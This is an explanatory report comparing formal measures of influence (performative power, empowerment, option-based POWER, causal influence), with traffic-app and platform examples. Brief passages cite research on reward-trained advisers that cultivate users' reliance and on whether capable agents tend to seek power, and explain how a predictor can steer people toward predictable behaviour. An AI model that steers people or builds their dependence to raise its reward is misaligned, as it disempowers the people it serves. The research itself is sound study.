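# Performative power compared with empowerment, option-based power and causal influence

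## What it means to measure influence

A navigation app forecasts that the ring road will be quiet at eight in the morning. Some drivers who read the forecast switch to the ring road, and by eight it is full. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses traffic forecasts as an example of a prediction that can defeat itself. It contrasts them with video recommendations, which can fulfil themselves because visitors are more likely to watch what a site displays prominently. Both are performative, meaning that the prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts.

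A performative forecast can still be accurate. Suppose that 70% of traffic takes the ring road when an app forecasts 20%, and 30% takes it when the app forecasts 80%. If drivers respond smoothly to forecasts in between, then some forecast between 20% and 80% will come true after the app publishes it. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved this in 1954. The app could publish that number every day and always be right while determining which road thousands of people use, so no one could detect its influence from its accuracy record.

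Several fields quantify influence, each with its own measure: research on predictive platforms uses performative power, artificial life uses empowerment, reinforcement learning uses option-based power, and statistics uses causal influence. Do these measures give the same result for the app? Does the app need a goal to have influence over drivers, or to have a lot of it?

### Capacity, exercise, incentive and aim

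In ordinary speech, "influence" covers four different things. A system may be able to change what people do (capacity), may actually do so (exercise), may score better when it does (incentive), and may be directed at doing so (aim). Even when the capacity is large, any of the other three can be missing.

A real case helps distinguish these measures of influence. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google changed the routing in its Maps app in ten US cities over six months. In each city, engineers picked roughly 100 congested road segments and, on some days, made the app prefer alternatives with similar travel times. Under 2% of trips received a different recommendation, and the median increase in speed on the targeted segments was about 2%.

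The experiment measured power being exercised, but the app would have had the capacity to steer drivers even if Google had never run it. The political theorist Steven Lukes held that power is a potentiality "that may never be actualized", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). This report calls that potential *steering capacity*, meaning how much a system could change what people do, whether or not it does so. The Google result gives a lower bound on the app's steering capacity but no upper bound, because the engineers used only detours that inconvenienced drivers slightly.

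Any figure for exercise also depends on the *reference state*, the behaviour against which the change is measured. Google compared its altered routing with its usual routing, which already redirects a great many cars. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) instead compares simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome in which every driver ignores the recommendations with simulations in which every driver follows them. At full adoption under heavy traffic, the number of road segments that any vehicle used fell by 4% to 14%, depending on the city and the service. An app's measured effect can therefore be very small relative to its own recent behaviour but considerable relative to a city without the app.

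A system's incentive to influence people depends on how its operator scores it. A traffic forecaster scored on last year's traffic can't improve its score by changing how people drive, because that traffic has already happened. If it is scored on the traffic that follows publication, it can improve its score by issuing forecasts that push drivers into a regular pattern. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, call the first procedure ex-ante optimization, or *learning*, and the second ex-post optimization, or *steering*. The incentive also depends on the time horizon. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an adviser that earns reward for approval in each round of a conversation. In one worked example, the adviser's best strategy builds up the person's reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen.

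Whether a system is aimed at an effect depends on what it would do if its actions had different effects. If drivers started doing the opposite of their app's recommendations, an app aimed at clearing the ring road would reverse them, whereas a forecast table in a newspaper would stay the same. In the Google experiment, the engineers aimed to relieve congestion. The routing software only applied a higher penalty to certain road segments, which was enough to influence drivers. Whether influence without intention counts as power is a separate dispute.

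A system can have a large effect without having an aim or an incentive. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 software agents, all running on the same GPT language model, choose repeatedly between two identical roads. Each day a broadcast named the road that had been less crowded the day before. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes. The broadcast was a fixed template with no score to improve, and nobody was trying to gain from a jam.

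### Power over people and power to act

Political theorists also distinguish "power over", which is getting other people to do things, from "power to", which is being able to do things oneself. Max Weber defined power in the first sense, as the probability that an actor can carry out their will despite resistance, while Thomas Hobbes defined it in the second, as a person's present means of obtaining some future good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists treat power over others as one special ability among the many a person might have, but Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg regard the two as different concepts that shouldn't be merged in a single account.

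It is hard to measure influence without separating power over others from the ability to get what one wants. A motorist alone on an empty road network can reach any destination but has power over nobody. The operator of a traffic app may be able to divert ten thousand cars, but we can't tell from that number alone whether diverting them can get the operator anything it wants.

An adviser's power and the power of the person it advises can move in opposite directions. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them reliable and stops checking them. A year later, that person can't reconstruct the route alone. Oberman defines the person's power by what they can still guarantee whatever the adviser says, and the adviser's power by how much its messages can change what would have happened without it. Oberman proves that as the person follows more of the advice,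 the adviser's power never falls and the person's never rises. The proof assumes that the messages can recommend anything the person could have done, and that the person's own fallback choices don't depend on the messages.

Still, a gain for one side does not always mean a loss for the other. When Google's engineers exercised power over a small share of drivers, speeds across all the affected roads rose by a median of around 0.35%, for app users and other drivers alike.

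### Dahl's comparison

Most later attempts to measure power over people resemble a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl gave in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do ...". Power therefore depends on how B's actions differ from what B would have done without A. Dahl imagines someone standing on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but the person has no power over them because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who diverts drivers from their usual route does have power over them.

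Dahl turns the comparison into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power is

M = p₁ − p₂.

If a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99% chance once the teacher threatens to fail anyone who does not, then M for the threat is 0.98. If a polite request leaves the chance at 1%, its M is zero. Dahl also requires that A's act come before B's response and that the two be connected in some way.

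M can be negative. Dahl's example is a son who goes swimming because his father asks him to stay at home and mow the lawn. Ezaki and colleagues report a similar case in the road game, where agents took the recommended road 54% of the time on average without the warning sentence and 4% with it, so the sentence has an M of about −0.50 for taking that road. Dahl confined the definition to relations among people, so applying it to software agents stretches it. M does not depend on what A intended.

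The encyclopedia lists Dahl's definition among those that identify power with its actual exercise. But the definition seems to fit power as a capacity at least as well. It uses the word "can" and compares two conditional probabilities, so the teacher's M is 0.98 whether or not the teacher ever makes the threat.

Dahl raised two difficulties that recur in every later measure. One is the chameleon, a senator who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it. If the guesses are perfect, a ranking based on voting records puts this senator at the top, even though the senator has influenced no one. Similarly, a perfect match between a traffic app's forecasts and actual traffic could mean that the app directed the drivers or only that it predicted their behavior well.

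Power also has no single scale. Dahl could bring ten students to a Friday examination with near certainty, while the New Haven police could keep about half of the cars parked near his office within the time limit. Dahl thought it was impossible to say which was more power, because no valid rule combines the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability. Anyone who reports power as one number has chosen a rule for combining them. For instance, averaging over people gives the same result for an app that adds 50 minutes to the trips of 2% of drivers as for one that adds one minute to every driver's trip.

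### The tools the measures use

**Causal inference.** Dahl's p₂ concerns what would have happened otherwise, which statisticians describe in terms of potential outcomes and interventions. A *potential outcome* is what a given person's data would be if the operator took a given action. For example, Ana's commute lasts 30 minutes if the app shows the ring road as clear and 42 if it shows a jam, but only one of these can happen on any one morning. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, as when an engineer tosses a coin each morning to decide which forecast goes out. Without an intervention, two variables can be related even if neither affects the other. On wet mornings the app predicts jams and many people work from home, so forecasts and traffic are related even if nobody reads the forecasts. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses the standard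 notation P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. This equals the ordinary conditional distribution only when the dependence comes from X acting on Y, with no common cause like the rain.

Influence is harder to measure on roads because drivers get in each other's way. Cornacchia and colleagues note that vehicles following the app share streets with vehicles ignoring it, which blurs the difference between the two groups. Google avoided splitting drivers within a day by switching whole cities between conditions from one day to the next. Ana's potential outcome must therefore be her commute if the operator took the action for everyone.

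The simplest summary of an intervention is the *average causal effect*, the difference in the mean outcome between two settings. It can be zero even when the intervention influences people. If a forecast makes half of the drivers switch from road A to road B and the other half switch from B to A, every driver changes roads but the share on each road stays the same. Something like this may have happened when Ezaki and colleagues had 240 people play the road game in groups of 20. Mean travel time was 62.0 minutes when people saw yesterday's travel times and 61.8 when they saw the tip with the warning, about what coin-flipping would give. Yet roughly four in five respondents said that the broadcast had influenced them moderately or strongly, some to follow it and others to do the opposite. Such after-the-fact reports are weak evidence, and no human group played without a broadcast, so we can't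 tell from the similar averages how much the broadcasts changed individual choices.

A *Markov decision process* models acting over time. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities with which each action leads to the next state. For example, a driver at a junction can turn left or right, and each turn leads to another junction. A *policy* is a rule that assigns actions to states, such as "turn left whenever the ring road shows red". A *reward* is a number attached to what happens, such as −1 for every minute on the road. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The effective horizon is on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99.

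*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. A driver's choice between two roads has an entropy of 1 bit if both are equally likely, and 0 bits if the driver always takes the same one. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose the app's forecast names road A or road B with equal chance, and 80% of drivers take the road it names. Knowing the forecast then cuts the uncertainty about a driver's road from 1 bit to 0.72, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits.

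Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot alone separate the chameleon from the policeman. It also depends on how often the app varies its forecast. If the app names road A every day, its forecast shares zero bits with the drivers' choices, even if they would readily have followed it to road B. The *channel capacity* is the largest mutual information obtainable by choosing the inputs freely. Janzing and colleagues say that mutual information captures factual influence and channel capacity captures potential influence, which is close to the distinction between exercise and capacity.

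*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. In the example above, road A gets 80% of drivers under one forecast and 20% under the other, so the distance is 0.6. The same behaviour scores 0.28 on another scale. Total variation does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are, so it would still be 0.6 if road B ended in a different town.

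### Four measures and the questions behind them

*Performative power* comes from competition policy. Hardt and colleagues wanted to know how much a digital platform can influence its participants, and their measure requires neither a definition of the platform's market nor knowledge of the firm's objective.

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment as a substitute for hand-made goals. They wanted a quantity that could guide any organism or robot, whatever its task, and chose the agent's control over what it will later sense. Control that the agent cannot perceive does not count, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) also stress.

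*POWER*, the main option-based measure in reinforcement learning, is part of a dispute over whether capable agents would tend to seek resources and control. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses POWER to compare how well different states position an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.

Measures of *causal influence* help people who draw causal diagrams. Janzing and colleagues wanted to tell strong arrows from weak ones, so that a researcher can decide which arrows to leave out of a description.

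Only performative power is defined in terms of a population of other people. Empowerment and POWER describe what an agent can do for itself, and the variables in a causal diagram can represent people or things, such as a forecast, a driver or the weather.

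## Performative power: how far a predictor can move a population

Hardt and colleagues measure a firm's power by how much participants' data would change if the firm changed what its algorithm does. Economists usually measure market power by prices or market share. The Lerner index, for instance, measures how far a firm can raise its price above its marginal cost. A free traffic app has no price to put into such an index, and its count of registered users includes people who never open it.

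### The definition

Their formula for performative power is

P = sup_{f ∈ F} (1/|U|) Σ_{u ∈ U} E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

U is the set of participants, such as the drivers in a city, and |U| is their number. z(u) is participant u's data in the reference state, usually what happens under the current system. F is the action set, which contains the predictors, rankings or messages that the investigator assumes the operator can deploy, and f is one of them. The potential outcome z_f(u) is what u's data would be if the operator took action f. The function dist gives the distance between two data points, and E averages over chance events such as the weather. The supremum, sup, is the largest value any action in F reaches, or the value the actions approach if none reaches it.

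Suppose a town has four drivers. The data are their commuting times, and the distance between two times is their difference in minutes. The app currently shows the ring road as clear. Its action set contains two alternatives.

| Driver | Current forecast | Show a jam on the ring road | Show a closed bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 42 | 30 |
| Ben | 40 | 34 | 44 |
| Chen | 25 | 25 | 33 |
| Dana | 50 | 44 | 50 |
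| Average change, ignoring sign | | 6 | 3 |

Showing a jam changes the four commutes by 12, 6, 0 and 6 minutes, an average of 6. Showing a closed bridge changes them by an average of 3 minutes. The app's performative power, P, is the larger average, 6 minutes.

The average causal effect of showing a jam is zero, because Ana's extra 12 minutes cancel what Ben and Dana save. These changes don't cancel in P, because the formula takes each person's distance before averaging.

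In the expectation, z(u) and z_f(u) must describe the same morning, with the same chance events, under two different forecasts. Suppose a driver picks a road by tossing a coin and never looks at the app. If z(u) and z_f(u) came from separate tosses, they would differ half of the time, and the app would seem to have power over someone who ignores it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same toss. For measurement, Hardt and colleagues avoid this problem by letting z(u) be a person's probabilities of choosing each item instead of the choice itself.

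An investigator who estimates the effect of a single action in F has a lower bound on P, because P is the largest effect of any action in F. An upper bound is much harder to get because it requires knowing something about every action in F.

### Viewers, creators and other choices

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), a study of how far search engines can redirect clicks, describes performative power as a family of definitions. An investigator has to choose the population, the data, the distance and the action set before P has a specific meaning.

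A video platform has power over at least two populations. For viewers, Hardt and colleagues let z(u) be the time viewer u spends on some genre, such as radical content, and measure distance as the difference in watch time. P is then the largest average change in watch time that any predictor in F could cause. For content creators, they let z(u) be the features of a channel, such as the length, type and description of its videos, which creators may adjust to rank higher.

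These readings can give very different results even for the same action by the same platform. If the platform starts to favour 20-minute videos, creators might double the length of their videos while viewers watch exactly as much radical content as before. The result also depends on how distance is defined. P measures the burden on creators if distance is based on the cost of producing a video, but the same changes may give a much smaller or larger number if it is based on the harm that the changed videos do to viewers.

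Performative power is usually lower when measured over a larger population. Suppose that 40% of a city's drivers use an app that could change their commutes by 5 minutes on average. The app's power over all the city's drivers is then at least 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give this lower bound for any group within a larger population. The actual value may be higher because diverted cars also slow down or speed up people who don't have the app. A large P over a whole market therefore requires both a strong effect on users and a large share of the market.

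Adding an action to F can never lower P, and one drastic action can determine P by itself. If F includes telling every driver that all the bridges are closed, any widely trusted app will have a huge P. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues chose conservative changes that a search engine could make, so that their result would be a plausible lower bound. They also point out that P can measure either what a platform could do, if F is a set of possible future changes, or what a past update did, if F contains only that update.

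*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) describes a related quantity for a company planning routes in the San Francisco Bay Area. If m of n sampled drivers change their route because of the predictions, the performative response rate is m/n. This rate is the average inside the supremum when the data are routes, the distance is 1 for a changed route and 0 otherwise, and the reference state has no predictions. It covers only the model the company deployed, so in the previous section's terms it measures exercise, whereas P measures capacity.

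### Performative prediction and the distribution map

Performative power grew out of *performative prediction*, a branch of machine learning that Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded in their 2020 paper *Performative Prediction*. In ordinary supervised learning, a firm has examples from a fixed distribution and picks the model parameters, θ, that give the lowest average loss. The loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. *Performative Prediction* replaces the fixed distribution with a *distribution map* D. D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying the model θ, or the distribution under an intervention on the model.

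The distribution can change even when people aren't gaming the model. Drivers who crowd onto a recommended road, for example, aren't trying to affect the forecast, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

The basic framework has no memory. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. The framework therefore can't describe a driver who stops trusting an app after three bad forecasts, although researchers have since proposed versions with memory. Performative power has a similar restriction, because Hardt and colleagues define an action as something the firm deploys at one fixed point in time.

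R(φ, θ) is the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about. A firm that deploys θ faces the data that θ brings about, so its average loss is R(θ, θ), which Perdomo and colleagues call the *performative risk*, PR(θ).

### Learning and steering

Let φ be the model that a firm used in the past. For any new model θ,

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

This identity holds because R(φ, θ) cancels, and it separates two ways of getting a low loss. R(φ, θ) is the loss of the new model on the old data, and a firm lowers it by finding better patterns in what people already do. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the data shifting when the firm deploys θ. The firm can make it negative by pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict.

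Learning, or ex-ante optimization, means choosing the model θ_learn that minimizes R(φ, θ). Steering, or ex-post optimization, means choosing the model θ_steer that minimizes the whole of PR(θ). A video platform can learn from its stored viewing records. To steer, it has to find out how viewers would respond to models it hasn't used yet, for example through randomized experiments. Hardt and colleagues state the distinction for predictive accuracy but note that it applies equally to other objectives, such as revenue.

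Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. The same mathematics can describe a video site with two equally large groups of visitors. Without forecasts, 70% of sports fans and 30% of other visitors watch a certain clip. The site displays the clip more prominently to people it expects to watch, so the share of a group that watches rises by 2.5 percentage points for every 10 points the group's forecast is above 50%, and falls at the same rate for forecasts below 50%. The loss is the squared error.

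| Strategy | Forecast for fans | Fans who then watch | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from data without forecasts | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retraining until nothing changes | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Steering | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The figures for other visitors mirror these, with a steering forecast of 10% and a resulting share of 20%. Steering gives the lowest loss even though its forecasts are wrong by 10 percentage points. The exaggerated forecasts push fans towards always watching and everyone else towards never watching, and behaviour near either extreme is easier to predict.

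The middle row shows *performative stability*. A site that trains on old data, deploys its model and retrains on the new data will raise its forecast for fans from 70% to 75%, then to 76.25%, and so on until the forecast matches the viewing it causes. At that point retraining no longer changes the model, although a better one exists.

Here the stable model is almost as good as the steering model, but in other cases it can be far worse. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) describes an example in which retraining converges to a model that maximizes the performative risk, which the firm wants to minimize.

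### How much steering can gain

Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm's ability to move people limits how much it can profit from moving them. Their proof uses the *Wasserstein distance* between distributions, also known as the earth mover's distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth and the other is the shape the pile should take, the Wasserstein distance is the amount of earth multiplied by the distance it travels, under the plan that minimizes this total.

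Unlike total variation distance, Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are. If every commute in a town goes from 30 minutes to 31, the Wasserstein distance is 1 minute. If every commute goes from 30 minutes to 90, it is 60 minutes. The total variation distance is 1 in both cases.

The lemma is that any two models in the action set produce distributions within 2P of each other in Wasserstein distance. One way to turn the current distribution into D(θ), the distribution that a model θ would produce, is to move each participant's data from its current value to its value under θ. The average distance moved is at most P. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, so the current distribution is also within P of D(θ). The same holds for any other model θ′, so by the triangle inequality D(θ) and D(θ′) are at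 most 2P apart.

The converse fails, because P can be large even when the distribution does not change. In the earlier example of drivers who swap roads in equal numbers, P is at its maximum if the distance is 0 between a road and itself and 1 between different roads, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of drivers across roads is zero. A forecaster scored only on the number of cars per road would gain nothing from this power.

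The bound also needs a limit on how sharply the loss responds to the data. The *Lipschitz constant* L is that limit: if a data point moves by a distance d, the loss changes by at most L × d. Proposition 1 of Hardt and colleagues states that

PR(θ_learn) ≤ PR(θ_steer) + 4LP.

In the proof, the firm trains θ_learn on the data from some earlier model φ in the action set. Deploying θ_learn moves the data by at most 2P, so its loss rises by at most 2LP. On the old data, θ_steer does no better than θ_learn, because θ_learn is the best model for those data. Deploying θ_steer also moves the data by at most 2P, which lowers its loss by at most 2LP. After deployment, θ_learn's loss therefore exceeds θ_steer's by at most 4LP.

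With L = 1 and P = 0.05, steering can reduce the loss by at most 0.2 compared with learning. If the old data come from the current system, which is also the reference state, each of the two moves is at most P, so the maximum reduction falls to 0.1.

Hardt and colleagues also bound the distance between the two models' parameters. If the loss has upward curvature of at least κ in θ, then θ_learn and θ_steer differ by at most √(8LP/κ). With the same L and P and κ = 2, the bound is about 0.45. Because of the square root, P must fall to a quarter of its value to halve the bound.

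Hardt and Mendler-Dünner caution that the bound on the gain isn't necessarily tight, and it is loose for the video site. The data are each visitor's group and whether they watch the clip, with a distance of 1 between points that differ only in viewing. The reference state is the site without forecasts. A forecast of 0% or 100% changes viewing in a group by 12.5 points, so P is 0.125. L is 1, so the cap is 0.5, but the actual gain from steering is 0.190 − 0.170 = 0.02. The cap is useless here because a site that always forecasts 50% already has a loss of only 0.25. Even the cap of 0.2 for P = 0.05 would be most of that loss. For squared error on yes-or-no outcomes, Proposition 1 rules out gains larger than 0.02 only when P is about 0.005 or less.

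The bound is still informative about firms with very little power. They resemble what economists call price takers, who must accept the market price because they can't change it. A firm with P = 0 can do no better than learn from existing data. The bound also applies to stable models, because a stable model is the best one for the data it produces. Retraining can therefore end as badly as in Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's example only if P or L is large enough.

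### Outside options, personalization and competition

Hardt and colleagues test whether P behaves like market power by applying it to *strategic classification*, a model in which a firm accepts or rejects people based on their features, and people can change those features at a cost. They do so only if acceptance is worth at least as much as the change costs, and they keep that cost as low as they can.

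People will spend at most their *surplus utility* on adapting to a predictor. This is the value of being accepted minus the value of their best alternative. Suppose a platform's promotion is worth €100 a month to a video creator, a rival site would bring in €70, and lengthening or shortening the videos costs €5 a minute. The surplus is €30, so the creator will change the length by up to 6 minutes. Hardt and colleagues prove that P is at most twice the change that the surplus can cover, which is 12 minutes here. The bound is doubled because creators may already have made their videos 6 minutes longer under the current rule, and a new rule could lead them to make videos 6 minutes shorter than they were originally. If the rival site also brought in €100, the platform would have no power over creators, even if it had a monopoly in its own line of business.

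A single rule usually can't move everyone this far. If the platform promotes videos of at least 20 minutes, creators who naturally make 16-minute videos will lengthen them, but those who make 10-minute or 30-minute videos won't change anything. With a separate rule for each creator, the platform can move all of them as far as they are willing to go, so personalization raises P to the highest value possible for these participants.

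Competition can reduce P to zero. Hardt and colleagues consider two firms that offer identical services and accept anyone above a threshold. Each gains from accepting a qualified person and loses the same amount from accepting an unqualified one. In equilibrium both firms use the same threshold. If one firm raises its threshold, everyone goes to the other and nobody's features change. If one firm lowers its threshold, it attracts everyone and people do change their features, but the firm loses money.

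Hardt and colleagues get P = 0 because they leave money-losing actions out of F. A firm able and willing to lose money for a year would have some power in the same market.

Power can also be divided among firms without disappearing. If participants choose at random among C identical firms, each firm has at most 1/C of the power that a monopolist would have. For example, if a single traffic app could change the average commute by five minutes, ten identical apps might each change it by half a minute. If the ten firms colluded, together they would have the monopolist's power. Hardt and colleagues mention common ownership as one way this could happen. A regulator who measured the firms one at a time could then miss most of the power in the market.

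These results assume that everyone knows the firm's rule and responds to it perfectly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that this assumption implies sudden jumps in behaviour that real populations often don't show. The results are better evidence that the definition agrees with standard economics than that any particular platform has a large or small P.

### What the definition leaves out

P does not depend on the operator's objective or, as Hardt and colleagues note, on whether the operator achieves it. This is useful to a regulator, who usually can't see a firm's objective. P is therefore the same whether the operator is eager to use its most powerful action, would never use it, or doesn't know which action it is.

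The definition also has no probability distribution over actions. An action the operator takes every day counts the same as one it will almost certainly never take, provided both are in F. Only the action with the largest effect determines P, so P doesn't reflect how many different outcomes the operator can choose between. An app with one alternative forecast that delays everyone by ten minutes has the same P as an app with a hundred forecasts that can produce any delay from zero to ten minutes.

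Finally, P does not distinguish benefit from harm, because a distance is the same in both directions. An app that could save every driver ten minutes has the same P as one that could delay every driver by ten minutes. Google's routing experiment made traffic slightly faster, and this would count towards its app's power as much as an equal slowdown.

Hardt and colleagues separate power from harm, calling them "two distinct normative concepts". They regard high performative power as a sign of potential harm and a reason for a regulator to investigate further. To infer harm from power, the investigator has to choose data that matter to people's welfare and a distance measure that reflects what people lose, and justify both choices.

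This is possible in strategic classification, because the distance can be the money that people spend. Suppose that loan applicants can raise their credit score for €1 per point, that a loan is worth €30 to them, and that paying for a higher score doesn't make them any more likely to repay. A lender that learns from old data sets its cutoff at 600, the score at which an applicant is as likely as not to repay. Applicants with scores from 570 to 599 then pay to reach 600, and the lender accepts many people it should have rejected. A lender that steers sets the cutoff at 630. Only people who started at 600 or above find it worthwhile to reach that cutoff, so the lender's decisions are as accurate as if nobody had changed their score. Creditworthy applicants who started below 630 bear the cost, which is as much as €30 for a loan worth €30 to them.

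## Empowerment: the information an agent's actions carry into the future

One traffic app has a single alternative forecast, which delays every driver by ten minutes. Another has a hundred forecasts, which produce a hundred different delays of up to ten minutes. The two apps have the same performative power but different empowerment, because empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between and tell apart. If drivers respond predictably and both apps can measure the delays, the first app can produce two outcomes and has an empowerment of 1 bit, while the second has about 6.6 bits.

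### Actions as messages

Information theory describes a channel by a table, p(y | x), of the probability that a receiver gets output y when a sender picks input x. The mutual information between input and output depends on this table and on how often the sender uses each input. Channel capacity is the maximum mutual information over all input distributions, so it depends only on the table.

Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's body and surroundings as a channel of this kind. The input is a sequence of n actions, and the output is what the agent's own sensor reads n steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

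E = max_{p(a)} I(A; S′).

A is the action sequence, S′ is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence. The maximum is over all distributions p(a).

In terms of entropy, I(A; S′) equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A), where the second term is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. In a deterministic world the actions settle the reading, so H(S′ | A) is zero. H(S′) is largest when all N reachable readings are equally likely, which gives

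E = log₂ N.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculate empowerment for an agent on an endless grid that can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two steps and 2n² + 2n + 1 in n steps. It can therefore reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but those that end in the same cell count as one option.

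An action carries less information when its effect is unreliable. In the earlier example, where 80% of drivers take the road that the app names, the forecast carries 0.28 bits about a driver's choice, compared with the 1 bit it would carry if every driver followed it.

Empowerment also avoids the problem of Dahl's chameleon, the senator who guesses how the majority will vote and votes with it. Capacity assumes that the sender controls the input completely, so p(s′ | a) has to describe the result of intervening on the action. If the senator voted at random, the majority's decision would almost never change, so the senator's capacity to affect it is close to zero.

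### Actions the agent may never take

The distribution that achieves the maximum need not resemble the agent's actual behavior. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the calculation to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell that remains. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) applies empowerment to people and likewise uses the maximizing distribution to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do. An app that publishes the same forecast every day therefore has as much empowerment as one that varies its forecast, if both could choose from the same set of forecasts.

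Assuming that the agent picks every action equally often is simpler but can hide real options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent chooses uniformly, it ends up in the common state 99% of the time, and the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats. The maximizing distribution puts half of the probability on the exceptional action and half on the other 99, which gives about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit, the correct value for an agent with two distinct options.

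The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is the usual way to find this distribution. It starts with equal probabilities, calculates how far each action's outcomes differ from the average outcome, shifts probability towards the more distinctive actions, and repeats until the result converges. In the example with 100 actions, one round raises the exceptional action's probability from 1% to 50%.

Duplicates become more of a problem over longer horizons. Jung and colleagues also describe a small world with a trap state that the agent can't leave. From one of the other states, the agent has two distinguishable options at every horizon from one to five steps, but a growing share of the possible sequences ends in the trap. The effective number of options therefore falls from 2 to 1.14 under uniform choice, while it stays at 2 under the maximizing distribution.

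### Horizon, sensor, feedback and noise

Computing empowerment requires choosing how far ahead to look (the horizon) and what to count as an observation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv computed the empowerment of every cell in a 10 × 10 maze for four horizons.

| Horizon in steps | Least empowered cell (bits) | Most empowered cell (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3.46 | 5.52 |
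| 10 | 4.50 | 6.41 |

At ten steps, the agent can reach roughly 23 cells from the worst position and 85 from the best. With a horizon of 100 steps it could reach the whole maze from anywhere, as Salge and colleagues point out, so every cell would score log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Empowerment would then be at its highest but useless for comparing positions. A short horizon, however, ignores anything just beyond it.

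The choice of sensor matters as much. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on the endless grid and let the agent push it. They compared two sensors without changing what the agent could do to the world. If the sensor reports only the agent's own position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. If it also reports the box's position, empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can produce about 221 combinations of the two positions.

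In its original form, empowerment excludes influence that the agent can't sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, this control over the neuron doesn't count. Similarly, a traffic app that collects no data after publishing its forecast has zero empowerment, even if the forecast empties the ring road every morning.

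An outside investigator can drop this restriction by choosing a different S′. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, note that early work let the agent sense the whole state of the world, which made empowerment a measure of influence on the whole world. The formula also allows S′ to be the routes that other people drive. Empowerment then measures influence over people, but the agent could no longer work it out from its own experience.

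An agent's empowerment also depends on what it knows at the start. On the endless grid, an agent with four possible moves has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows where it is. Salge and colleagues show that it has none if it has no idea of its starting cell, because its next position is completely uncertain whichever way it moves.

Most empowerment calculations are open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed so far. Suppose two doors lead to two rooms, and each morning someone swaps the rooms at random and labels each door with the room behind it. An agent that commits to the left or right door beforehand cannot control which room it enters, so its empowerment over rooms is zero. If it can read the labels before choosing, its empowerment is 1 bit. For people, who look before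 acting, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop form that considers the whole path of states, not just the last state. At each step, this form counts only the information that the actions so far give about the next state.

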